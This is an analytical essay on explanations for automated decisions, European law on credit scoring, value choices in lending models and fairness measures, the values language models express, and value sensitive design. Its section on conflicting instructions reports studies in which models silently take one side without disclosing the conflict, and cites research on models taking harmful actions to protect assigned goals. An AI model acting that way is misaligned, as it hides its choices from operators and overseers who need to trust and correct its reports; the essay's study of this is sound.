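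A harder version of the objection is that people often explain their own decisions incorrectly, so requiring correct explanations from software holds it to a standard that no official meets. Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that an imperfect explanation still gives others something to judge. A colleague can tell a loan officer that her reason for refusing an application is a bad one, and can remind her of that reason when she approves a nearly identical application the following week.

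It also seems reasonable to require counterfactual tests of software but not of people, because they are easy for an auditor to run on a model and impossible to run on a loan officer, who would remember the original file. This double standard isn't unfair to the software, but it could harm applicants, because a lender that finds the requirements too burdensome may keep its erratic loan officers when a model would have treated applicants better.

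### What European law requires

European data protection law holds software to a different standard from people. A loan applicant refused by software alone has rights that she would not have if a loan officer refused her on a hunch. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An operator may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if she has explicitly consented. When the operator relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

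Lawyers argued for years about whether these provisions amount to a right to an explanation. Kim and Routledge recount that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read the GDPR as requiring only a general description of the system before it makes a decision. Selbst and Powles thought it also required an explanation afterwards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled twice on credit scoring. The *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks. If only the bank counted as making a decision, an applicant could be left without an explanation, since the agency would not have decided anything and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank draws strongly on it.

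The second case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract for ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good. The court's expert thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

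In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. However complex the system is, the operator must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. If the operator claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

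The judges added that it might suffice to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation can hide a bad reason, such as a deduction for living in a certain district. But the operator must also make clear which data it used, which should reveal the district, so the two parts of the ruling work better together than alone. Much of the Court's reasoning resembles Vredenburgh's. The Court says that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It says less about helping them do better next time.

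The GDPR provisions apply only when software decides alone or, after *SCHUFA*, when somebody relies heavily on its output. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* partly fills this large gap. It covers decisions that an operator takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those in which a human makes the final decision. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

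It isn't entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and doesn't affect provisions the amendments don't address. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and an operator could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

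The European Commission has also proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) fears that the changes could let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract simply because it had designed its service that way. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have agreed their negotiating position, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own. Until both sides agree on a text, Articles 15 and 22 remain unchanged.

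### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption that people who can see how a system works will notice when it goes wrong. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see how the model weighed each fact about the apartment, while others saw only the prediction of a functionally identical model.

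People who saw the workings of a model that used few facts were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice any more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, for instance on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. The participants were not property experts, and a judge who applied the same three rules every week might do better, but the result weakens the case for readable models as a way to catch errors on the spot.

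People also make poor use of accurate systems that give only an answer, so withholding explanations doesn't solve the problem. Buijsman collects much of the evidence. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 86% of the time and were allowed to change their answers. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the system. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

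Other people trust such systems too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with AI advice. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. Candelon and colleagues found a similar problem among 758 management consultants. On business problems for which GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than consultants who worked alone. Those briefly trained to use it did even worse than those who used it without training.

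Buijsman concludes from this that if explanations would help decision-makers judge when to follow a system, even people who care only about results have a reason to require them. Defenders of opaque systems say that accuracy is what matters, but when a human makes the final decision, a more accurate system doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions.

Several studies that Buijsman cites tested the usual kinds of explanation, such as showing people which facts had counted most or giving them counterfactual explanations, and found little or no improvement in their decisions. He points out that the explanations often didn't improve people's understanding of the system either, and argues that the studies therefore provide little evidence about the effects of real understanding. That is a fair point, but the case for explanations then rests on a small number of more encouraging experiments. Vasconcelos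 and colleagues, and later de Jong and colleagues, designed explanations that made the system's answer easier to check. Their participants relied on wrong answers less often and performed better overall.

Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that offered either just the answer or the answer with an explanation. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more. When its answers became less accurate, they relied on it as much as before, and those who had relied on it most did worst.

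In these studies, explanations seem to be useful when they make checking an answer less work than solving the problem from scratch. Telling a loan officer that income had a weight of 0.4 in the decision does little to help her check it. If the software flags that the income on the form doesn't match the payslip on page seven, she can compare the two herself.

All of these participants were making decisions, but the arguments for a right to explanation mostly concern the people decisions are made about. A refused applicant knows her own circumstances better than any reviewer, so she may be better at spotting a false entry, though she is less able to judge whether a rule is reasonable. An experiment would bear directly on Vredenburgh's argument if it gave refused applicants different kinds of explanation, then counted how many appealed with good reason and how many qualified the next time.

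Buijsman recommends avoiding opaque systems whose output is close to the final decision, because they leave a human with little to do except agree or disagree. He doesn't conclude that operators must give up opaque systems altogether. A lender could use one to check an applicant's documents for signs of forgery, while a loan officer made the decision on grounds she could explain without mentioning the software. The applicant could still get an explanation, but the lender would lose any advantage an opaque model had in predicting who will repay.

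Members of the public might not want a lender to give up accuracy for interpretability. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed nearly 2,500 people across several studies. Respondents valued interpretability, and considered it more important when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. But when they had to trade it against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same situations. This weakens any claim that most people would refuse to give up interpretability for accuracy. It doesn't settle what an operator owes a particular applicant, who may care less about average accuracy once she suspects that the system was wrong about her.

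### What happens when applicants know the rule?

Operators often object that people who learn from an explanation how to succeed also learn how to cheat. Whether disclosure does any damage depends on what people change in response.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Of the 600 who have a landline telephone, 5% would default, and of the 400 who don't, 20% would. The lender earns £100 when a borrower repays and loses £500 when one defaults, so it breaks even if one borrower in six defaults. It therefore lends only to people with landlines. Then it publishes this rule, and 200 of the other applicants install a landline. The telephone doesn't make them any more likely to repay, so 160 of them repay and 40 default, and the lender's result on these loans is

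160 × £100 − 40 × £500 = −£4,000.

The borrowers, meanwhile, have paid for telephones they didn't want.

Now suppose that the two groups differ in how much they owe, and the lender announces that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed 35% of their income. Again 200 people change their circumstances in order to qualify, this time by paying off debt. Because they owe less, their default rate falls from 20% to, say, 8%. Now 184 repay and 16 default:

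184 × £100 − 16 × £500 = £10,400.

These applicants also changed a fact about themselves because a rule rewarded it, but here the lender gains as well as the borrowers, because debt is a cause of default and not just a sign of it, as the lack of a landline was. Even in the landline example, 160 people who were always going to repay got loans that the secret rule would have denied them. The lender would have lost nothing if it had earned £125 on each good loan instead of £100.

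Vredenburgh deals with gaming in a footnote. A university that wants to rise in a ranking may build the recreational facilities that the ranking counts, without making its students better off. She proposes that explanations describe what causes the desired outcome, so that people work on the causes rather than the signs. That would help, but a lender may not know which facts about borrowers cause repayment, because records of past loans show only what correlates with it. Finding out takes research, as she acknowledges, so these explanations take more work to produce than a printout of the model's rules.

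The advice can also mislead. An applicant might do everything that makes people better at repaying and still be refused because the model favors people with a landline. To be honest with her, the lender would have to disclose the landline rule or drop it. Dropping it would make the model somewhat less accurate, but the rule would lose much of its predictive value anyway once applicants found out about it.

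A broker who submits hundreds of loan applications can work out much of a lender's secret rule for approving them, so secrecy mainly keeps the rule from people who can't afford a broker. Secrecy is also a weak defence against lying. A lender worried that applicants will falsely claim to have paid off their debts should ask for bank statements.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a rule only selects people for inspection. A benefits agency can publish its exact rules for entitlement but keep secret which patterns prompt an inspection, because fraudsters would avoid those patterns and honest claimants have no need to. An honest claimant selected for inspection loses an afternoon, provided that a person examines her case properly. The Australian system, by contrast, sent out debt notices based on its calculation, so the recipients needed to know how it worked.

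## How do values get into a decision system?

A lender may explain every refusal accurately and still use a model that counts the wrong things. Often nobody at the lender deliberately chose those things. Developers answered questions that looked technical, such as what to predict or how to score mistakes, but their answers depended on a judgement about what matters. A system that depends on such a judgement is value-laden, even if nobody made the judgement openly.

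In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum sorted unfairness in software by its source. Existing bias is already present in society and gets into a program through its records or the people who commission it. Technical bias comes from the tools and the limits of the design. For example, the screens on which travel agents booked flights showed only a few at a time, so the order of the list strongly influenced which airline got the booking. Emergent bias appears only in use, when circumstances change or somebody uses the program for a purpose its designers didn't intend. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies this scheme to machine learning and argues that biased data are only part of the problem there too.

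### What to predict

A lender wants to find good borrowers, but its records don't label them, so its developers have to pick an outcome they can measure. If they choose "missed three payments within a year", the model will count a borrower who fell behind in the spring and later repaid everything as a failure. If they choose profit, a customer who pays a late fee every other month may look better than one who always pays on time. Making the model more accurate wouldn't help, because it would only get better at finding borrowers whose late payments make them profitable.

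*The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, cites American medical software that led to better care for white patients than for comparable Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues reported the problem in 2019 and traced it to the choice of what to predict. Hospitals used the software to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The developers may well have seen cost as just a convenient measure of illness.

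### What the records leave out

The assumptions of the people who collect a dataset affect what others can learn from it. Tsamados and colleagues point out that software for predicting how patients will fare uses vital signs, which hospitals can quantify, but ignores a patient's will to live. Similarly, a credit file may list every late card payment but omit ten years of rent paid on time. A careful tenant then looks much like someone with no record, because of a record-keeping decision that had nothing to do with the lender's model.

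Existing bias also affects which outcomes a lender observes. Suppose its loan officers used to refuse nearly all taxi drivers. The lender then has few repayment records for drivers, and it won't collect more if the model learns to refuse them too. Existing bias can then lead to emergent bias, because each new round of training uses data that the model's own decisions have filtered.

Refusals also hurt drivers who would have repaid. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes a model of lending by Liu and colleagues in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment, falls after a default and stays the same after a refusal. These drivers therefore miss both the loan and the chance to improve their scores. But lending to people who can't repay hurts them too, since a default leaves them with a lower score than a refusal would have.

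### How bad is each mistake?

Developers also choose which measure of error to minimise in training. The obvious one is the share of cases the model gets wrong, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. If 5% of applicants default, a model that approves everybody is right 95% of the time. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, reports that when one outcome is rare, a standard program for building decision trees often prunes the tree to a single node, which assigns everyone to the common class.

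A model that estimates probabilities avoids this problem, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off level of risk above which the lender refuses people. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, the default is 50%. The library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, says this is probably not the best choice for credit data. A developer who keeps the default has still made the value judgement that refusing a good borrower is exactly as bad as lending to a bad one, and this is technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

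The right cut-off depends on what the two mistakes cost. Suppose a lender earns 100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 900 on a default. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 900 = 100 − 1,000p,

which is positive when *p* is below 10%. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender would approve an applicant with a 40% chance of default and lose 300 on average.

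So far only the lender's money counts. But the borrower may want the loan for a car that gets her to a better job. Suppose the loan is worth 200 to each borrower who repays it. The expected value to both parties together is

(1 − p) × 300 − p × 900 = 300 − 1,200p,

and the cut-off rises to 25%. An applicant with a 15% chance of default is refused under one valuation and approved under the other. The prediction is exactly the same, and so is everything else about her.

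Defaulting hurts borrowers as well. If each default costs the borrower 300, perhaps through a damaged credit record, the total is 300 − 1,500p and the cut-off falls back to 20%. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) values the bank's profit and the borrowers' benefit separately. It suggests working out the borrowers' figures through dialogue between the people affected and experts on the effects of financial decisions.

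Someone has to pay for the more generous cut-off. If the borrower gains 200 from a repaid loan and loses nothing by defaulting, a loan with a 20% chance of default is worth 160 to her on average, but the lender loses an average of 100. A public lender might accept that loss. A private one would probably refuse the loan or charge more. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) point out in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that a bank's decision depends on its interest rate and business strategy as well as on the probability of repayment. If the lender earned 225 on each repaid loan instead of 100, its own cut-off would be 225 / (225 + 900), or 20%, so the applicant would get her loan but bear the cost herself.

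Developers can also inherit a value judgement by using the costs supplied with a dataset. A well-known set of German credit records comes with a table in which approving a bad customer costs five times as much as refusing a good one. To minimise expected cost under this table, a lender would refuse any applicant whose probability of being a bad customer is above one in six. Elkan found that the table measures the lender's gains and losses from different starting points, though correcting this doesn't change the cut-off. On the usual reading, the 5 stands for the lost loan and the 1 for the lost profit, so the table gives no weight to the borrower's interests.

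### One score, two groups

A lender that has settled on a cut-off may still treat groups of applicants differently in ways that some measures of fairness detect and others don't. Suppose two groups apply, the cut-off is a 25% risk of default, and the lender's model gives only two scores. In both groups, 90% of people with a high score would repay, as would 30% of those with a low score, so a score means the same thing for everyone. Only people with high scores get loans.

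| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores (approved) | 80 | 30 |
| Low scores (refused) | 20 | 70 |
| People who would repay | 72 + 6 = 78 | 27 + 21 = 48 |
| Repayers refused | 6 of 78 (8%) | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 22 (36%) | 3 of 52 (6%) |

A member of group B who would have repaid is more than five times as likely to be refused a loan as a member of group A who would have repaid. Yet the lender applied the same rule to everyone, and its scores described both groups equally accurately.

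Scantamburlo and colleagues define three common measures of fairness, and this lender meets only the first. Sufficiency requires that among people who receive the same decision, the same share would repay in each group. The lender meets this because in both groups, 90% of the people it approves and 30% of those it refuses would repay. Independence requires equal approval rates, but the lender approves 80% of one group and 30% of the other. Separation requires the same approval rate in each group among people who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. The last two rows of the table show how far the lender's approval rates differ on this measure.

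The lender could equalise the share of people who would repay but are refused. To lower group B's rate to 8%, it would have to approve about 58 of the group's 70 low scorers, of whom about 41 would default. It could instead raise group A's rate to 44% by refusing about 31 of that group's high scorers, which wouldn't help anyone in group B. A more accurate model would reduce the conflict, but only a perfect one would remove it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved around 2016 that scores can't generally mean the same thing in both groups and also produce equal error rates, unless the groups have the same underlying rate of repayment or the predictions are perfect.

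Their work followed a public dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. In 2016 ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind the program replied that defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate, whatever their race. Both could be right, just as both descriptions of the lender are. Because the recorded rearrest rates differed between the groups, a program that met the company's standard would have difficulty also meeting ProPublica's.

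Arithmetic alone can't determine which standard courts should use. A judge has a good reason to want a score to mean the same for every defendant, because otherwise she would have to interpret it differently according to race. But that consistency does little for a man who stays in jail because the score wrongly predicted he would commit a crime. Weighing his detention against a crime by somebody the court released requires a value judgment. The choice of which outcome to predict also matters, because if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can correspond equally well to arrests in both groups and still exaggerate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

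Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate is too narrow. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still ask whether a state should lock anyone up for a crime it merely expects. He treats measures of fairness as diagnostic tools that may reveal a problem, rather than conditions a designer must satisfy. His discussion of hiring software supports this. One tool that assessed applicants from videos gave much higher scores to the same video after someone digitally added a bookshelf. Software that picked candidates at random would have equal error rates for every group, so it would pass many audits for bias, but nobody should use it to choose staff.

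### Can developers leave the values to others?

Philosophers have long argued about whether scientists can avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If Rudner is right, even a program that only labels an applicant "will repay" contains a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

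Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever uses the result weigh the consequences of being wrong. One finding may serve many purposes with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence would suit all of them.

Lenders can follow this advice easily, since many models produce a probability anyway. Elkan recommends much the same procedure on technical grounds, saying that developers should train the model on the data as they are, then calculate the best decision from its probabilities and the cost of each mistake. Scantamburlo and colleagues likewise distinguish the person who builds the prediction model from the person who makes the decision, and the two may work for different companies. They argue that a prediction alone can't be unfair, and that COMPAS therefore discriminates only once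 judges act on its scores. Those who build the model are still responsible for making it robust and for telling the decision-maker what she needs to know to use it fairly.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. Someone who reports a 12% chance of default has accepted 12% as the right figure, on evidence that could mislead her. Heather Douglas strengthened this objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing to choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. A developer faces similar borderline cases. If she counts borrowers who paid two months late as defaulters, everyone's estimated risk goes up, and a loan officer who sees only the final percentage can't undo the developer's choice.

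Jeffrey's reply seems to work for the cut-off but not for the earlier steps. It is still valuable, because a bank that has to write down 100, 900 and 200 gives its regulator three figures to dispute, while "approve" or "refuse" reveals none of them. But the reply helps only if decision-makers receive a probability and know what went into it. A judge who sees the words "high risk" is getting a prediction to which someone else has already applied a cut-off.

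### What values do language models express?

When a lender asks a language model whether to approve a loan, the model may answer without giving a probability or a cut-off. Any weighing of mistaken approvals against mistaken refusals is implicit in the model's training and instructions, so researchers have to infer its values from what it writes.

Anthropic's own researchers carried out the largest studies, which concern the company's Claude models. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined 308,210 conversations in which Claude's answers required interpretation rather than just facts. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence an answer. A Claude model labelled the values and found 3,307 different ones. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while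 three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than one in 2,500. These figures are little help in predicting whether a model would favour a bank or an applicant, since it can be helpful to either.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares three models in 20 languages. The researchers reduced a long list of values to four scales, such as one from deference to caution. After they controlled for topic, task and the values users expressed, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference and warmth. The models' answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi may therefore get a better impression of it than someone who asks in Russian. Anthropic acknowledges that the values vary in ways it did not deliberately choose.

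The differences between models are small compared with those between individual conversations. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the controls, and Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied, did the labelling. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models respond on average than of what they will tell any one person.

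Conflicts between values reveal more about a model's priorities. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Models from the same company also differed on some values, including business effectiveness and social equity. A lender that changes its model supplier may therefore unintentionally change the values that guide its decisions.

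A model's priorities also depend on how researchers ask about them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and then 1,440 concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, benevolence towards people close at hand and respect for tradition became more important in all ten models, while concern for humanity as a whole became less important in eight. When the instructions required an immediate, binding choice, security became more important in every model. An operator therefore can't rely on a questionnaire to predict how a model will treat actual applicants. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research, including a study in which priorities shifted between multiple-choice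 and open-ended answers.

A single sentence can change a model's priorities. In the same experiments with dilemmas, the researchers told two models to act as someone governed by one supreme principle, and that principle rose to the top of the model's ranking all 20 times, even when it was power or pleasure. But when asked to criticise a value, all ten models still defended concern for humanity and independence of thought to some extent, while they readily criticised achievement and tradition. Another language model scored all these answers, but its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

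### When the instructions conflict

Companies that develop language models try to fix these priorities in advance by writing specifications of how a model should behave. But the principles in a specification can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. All five broke it in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most with one another, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. In some of these cases, no answer could satisfy every principle. For example, refusing a risky request meant failing to assume good intentions, while complying broke a safety rule. The three language models that acted as judges often interpreted the specification differently, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

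An operator adds its own instructions, which may also conflict. A bank might tell a model to protect the bank's capital and also to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts by giving five models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but stated it openly in only 22% of their answers while carrying out a task.

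The models simply took one side in 45% of their answers. In the buyer and seller case, 48% of the answers favoured the buyer and 14% the seller. Even among answers that looked like compromises, 35% leaned one way. The models were small or medium-sized and each task took a single exchange, so the strongest models may disclose such conflicts more often. But a bank that reads only the final recommendation can't tell whether the model detected the conflict or how it resolved it.

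Conflicts can also arise between the operator's standing instructions and a user's request. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that eight models with public weights followed the standing instruction in 10% to 96% of such cases. Without a conflict, every model complied at least 94% of the time, so the instructions weren't hard to follow. They concerned format and style, so the results may not carry over to instructions about values. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a sentence about fairness in its instructions will prevail over an employee's request for fewer bad loans.

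A lender could estimate how its model implicitly weighs repaid loans against defaults by running old applications through it, grouped by how often similar borrowers defaulted. Suppose the model approves most people up to a risk of about 20% and refuses most above it. If a default costs 900, the model is behaving as if a repaid loan were worth 225, although the lender earns only 100. The lender might be happy to count the extra 125 as the benefit to the borrower, but nobody there chose that figure, and a new version of the model or a reworded instruction could change it.

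## How can a decision system be made sensitive to values?

A lender can deliberately choose the values its decision system uses to weigh repaid loans against defaults. The system's designers can find out what matters to the people concerned and build it accordingly, or the lender can use a system that responds to morally relevant facts by itself.

### Finding out what matters

Batya Friedman and her colleagues have been developing value sensitive design since the 1980s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life. They divide design work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and expect designers to go back and forth between them.

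In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake, and what to do when those values conflict. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In lending, the loan officer is a direct stakeholder. The applicant, who may never see the software, is an indirect stakeholder even though she has the most to lose. A company that tests its product only on users won't get her feedback.

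Empirical investigations use interviews, surveys or experiments to study people, and sometimes show that people don't do what they say they do. Technical investigations study how a technology's features support or hinder particular values. For example, an office video link that blurs the picture protects privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in. Designers can look for such effects in existing products or invent features that support a particular value.

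Friedman and colleagues tried the method on web browsers. The value they studied was informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They began with a definition of consent, under which a website must disclose the likely harms and benefits, and the user must understand them, be competent to decide, be free from pressure, and have a clear chance to refuse. They then examined how the two main browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. Cookies had become more visible, but a newly installed browser still accepted all of them, and neither browser told users what harm a particular cookie might do.

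The team redesigned the Mozilla browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, an entry appeared in a sidebar, red if the cookie came from a third party and green otherwise. Users could click the entry to manage that cookie. Trials during development showed that the team's definition of consent was incomplete, because people who have to answer too many trivial requests stop paying attention and then agree to something important without reading it. The researchers therefore added minimal distraction to their criteria.

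The project changed both the browser and the researchers' idea of what consent requires. But Friedman and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It is stronger evidence that the method can change a design than that the method protects many people's privacy.

### From fairness to a requirement

Programmers can't implement "fairness" until someone defines it for the system they are building. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers first decide what the value means. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what. Designers then specify norms for the setting and requirements that engineers can implement. They can also work upwards from an existing requirement by asking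 which norm or value it serves.

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* points out that none of these steps is a logical deduction. Two careful teams could therefore start with the same value and end up with different requirements.

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) uses mortgages as an example. It distinguishes fairness between the bank and the customer, fairness between customers, and fairness over time, which rules out drastic policy changes without warning. The hierarchy for fairness between customers might look like this, with a test added in the last row.

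| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Fair treatment of applicants |
| Norm | Applicants in comparable situations get the same decision |
| Requirement | Applicants in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes within $100 a month of each other, get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000 |
| Test | Search the bank's decisions for pairs who meet these conditions but got different decisions |

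Aler Tubella and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. They add that deciding who is comparable can introduce bias, since a bank that looks at expected income over ten years will favour people with permanent jobs over those with temporary ones.

The requirement is also much stricter than it looks. Suppose 40 applicants aged 30 to 34 want similar loans, and their monthly incomes run from $2,000 to $5,900 in steps of $100. Each must get the same decision as the applicant earning $100 more, so all 40 must get the same decision. The bank must therefore either lend to the person on $2,000 or refuse the person on $5,900.

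The designers could instead require the estimated risk to change gradually, say by no more than one percentage point for each $100 of income. An auditor can test this requirement too, and it allows a cut-off. But an applicant who misses the cut-off by $50 may reasonably feel that this is no longer the fairness she asked for.

### When two values conflict

A requirement that serves one value often conflicts with another value. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest a norm that a mortgage is affordable, and the bank should grant it, if the payments take up less than 30% of the customer's income. To protect privacy, they suggest that the bank ask only for information that customers already give the tax agency. They imagine a couple who are expecting a child and plan to work part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of its present level.

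If the couple earn $4,000 a month, payments of $1,100 take up 27.5% of their income and the bank approves the loan. After the birth they will earn $3,000, and the same payments will take up 36.7%. The bank can't allow for this because the privacy norm prevents it from asking about their plans.

Van de Poel lists several ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can put both values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, look for a new design that avoids the conflict, or specify one of the values differently. For instance, the bank could require every applicant's payments to stay below 30% of their income even if that income fell by a quarter. It would then have no reason to ask who is pregnant, which would protect the privacy of couples who intend to work less. But the most that anyone earning $4,000 a month could pay would drop from $1,200 to $900, so some couples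 who never intended to work less would be refused a mortgage.

Someone who joins the bank five years later may not know why the rule about a 25% fall in income exists. IEEE (2021), a professional association of engineers, addresses this problem in its standard IEEE 7000. Organisations that follow it identify and rank ethical values with selected stakeholders, then keep a record of the requirements and risks they derive from each value. Before removing the rule, the new employee could look up which value it serves.

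In value-based engineering, a method built on the standard, teams consider a product from the perspective of several ethical theories. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, concluded from their study that different theories encourage different views of the same technology. For example, someone counting harms and benefits might ask how many borrowers will default, while someone thinking about duties might ask whether the bank may use a person's birthplace at all.

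IEEE 7000 prescribes a process, so a company could follow it carefully and still give applicants' interests very little weight. There is also little independent evidence that it leads to better systems. *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, reports that BMW and UNICEF tested the standard successfully, but the university teaches the method and promotes it. A fair trial would have two teams build the same software, one with the standard and one without, and nobody seems to have done that.

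### The glass box

If designers state their requirements in terms of a system's inputs and outputs, someone can check whether the system meets them without knowing how it works. Aler Tubella and colleagues call this approach a glass box. It has an interpretation stage, which produces the requirements, and an observation stage, in which a person or program monitors the inputs and outputs. For the mortgage system, the monitor would check that the system receives only data the tax agency has, and would raise an alarm if the system refused someone whose payments would be below 30% of their income.

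The approach works as well for a neural network or a language model as for a list of rules. It doesn't explain why the system refused someone, but it can show that the refusal stayed within limits that people have agreed on and can read. Within those limits, the system can use its own methods. For example, it may still lend to a rich customer whose payments exceed 30% of her income, because the norm only forbids certain refusals.

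Setting the limits is difficult. Suppose the monitor caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4%, the cap is 6%, which seems reasonable. When the central bank's rate falls to zero, so does the cap, and the bank would have to lend without interest. A cap of two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this, but Aler Tubella and colleagues worry that it might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

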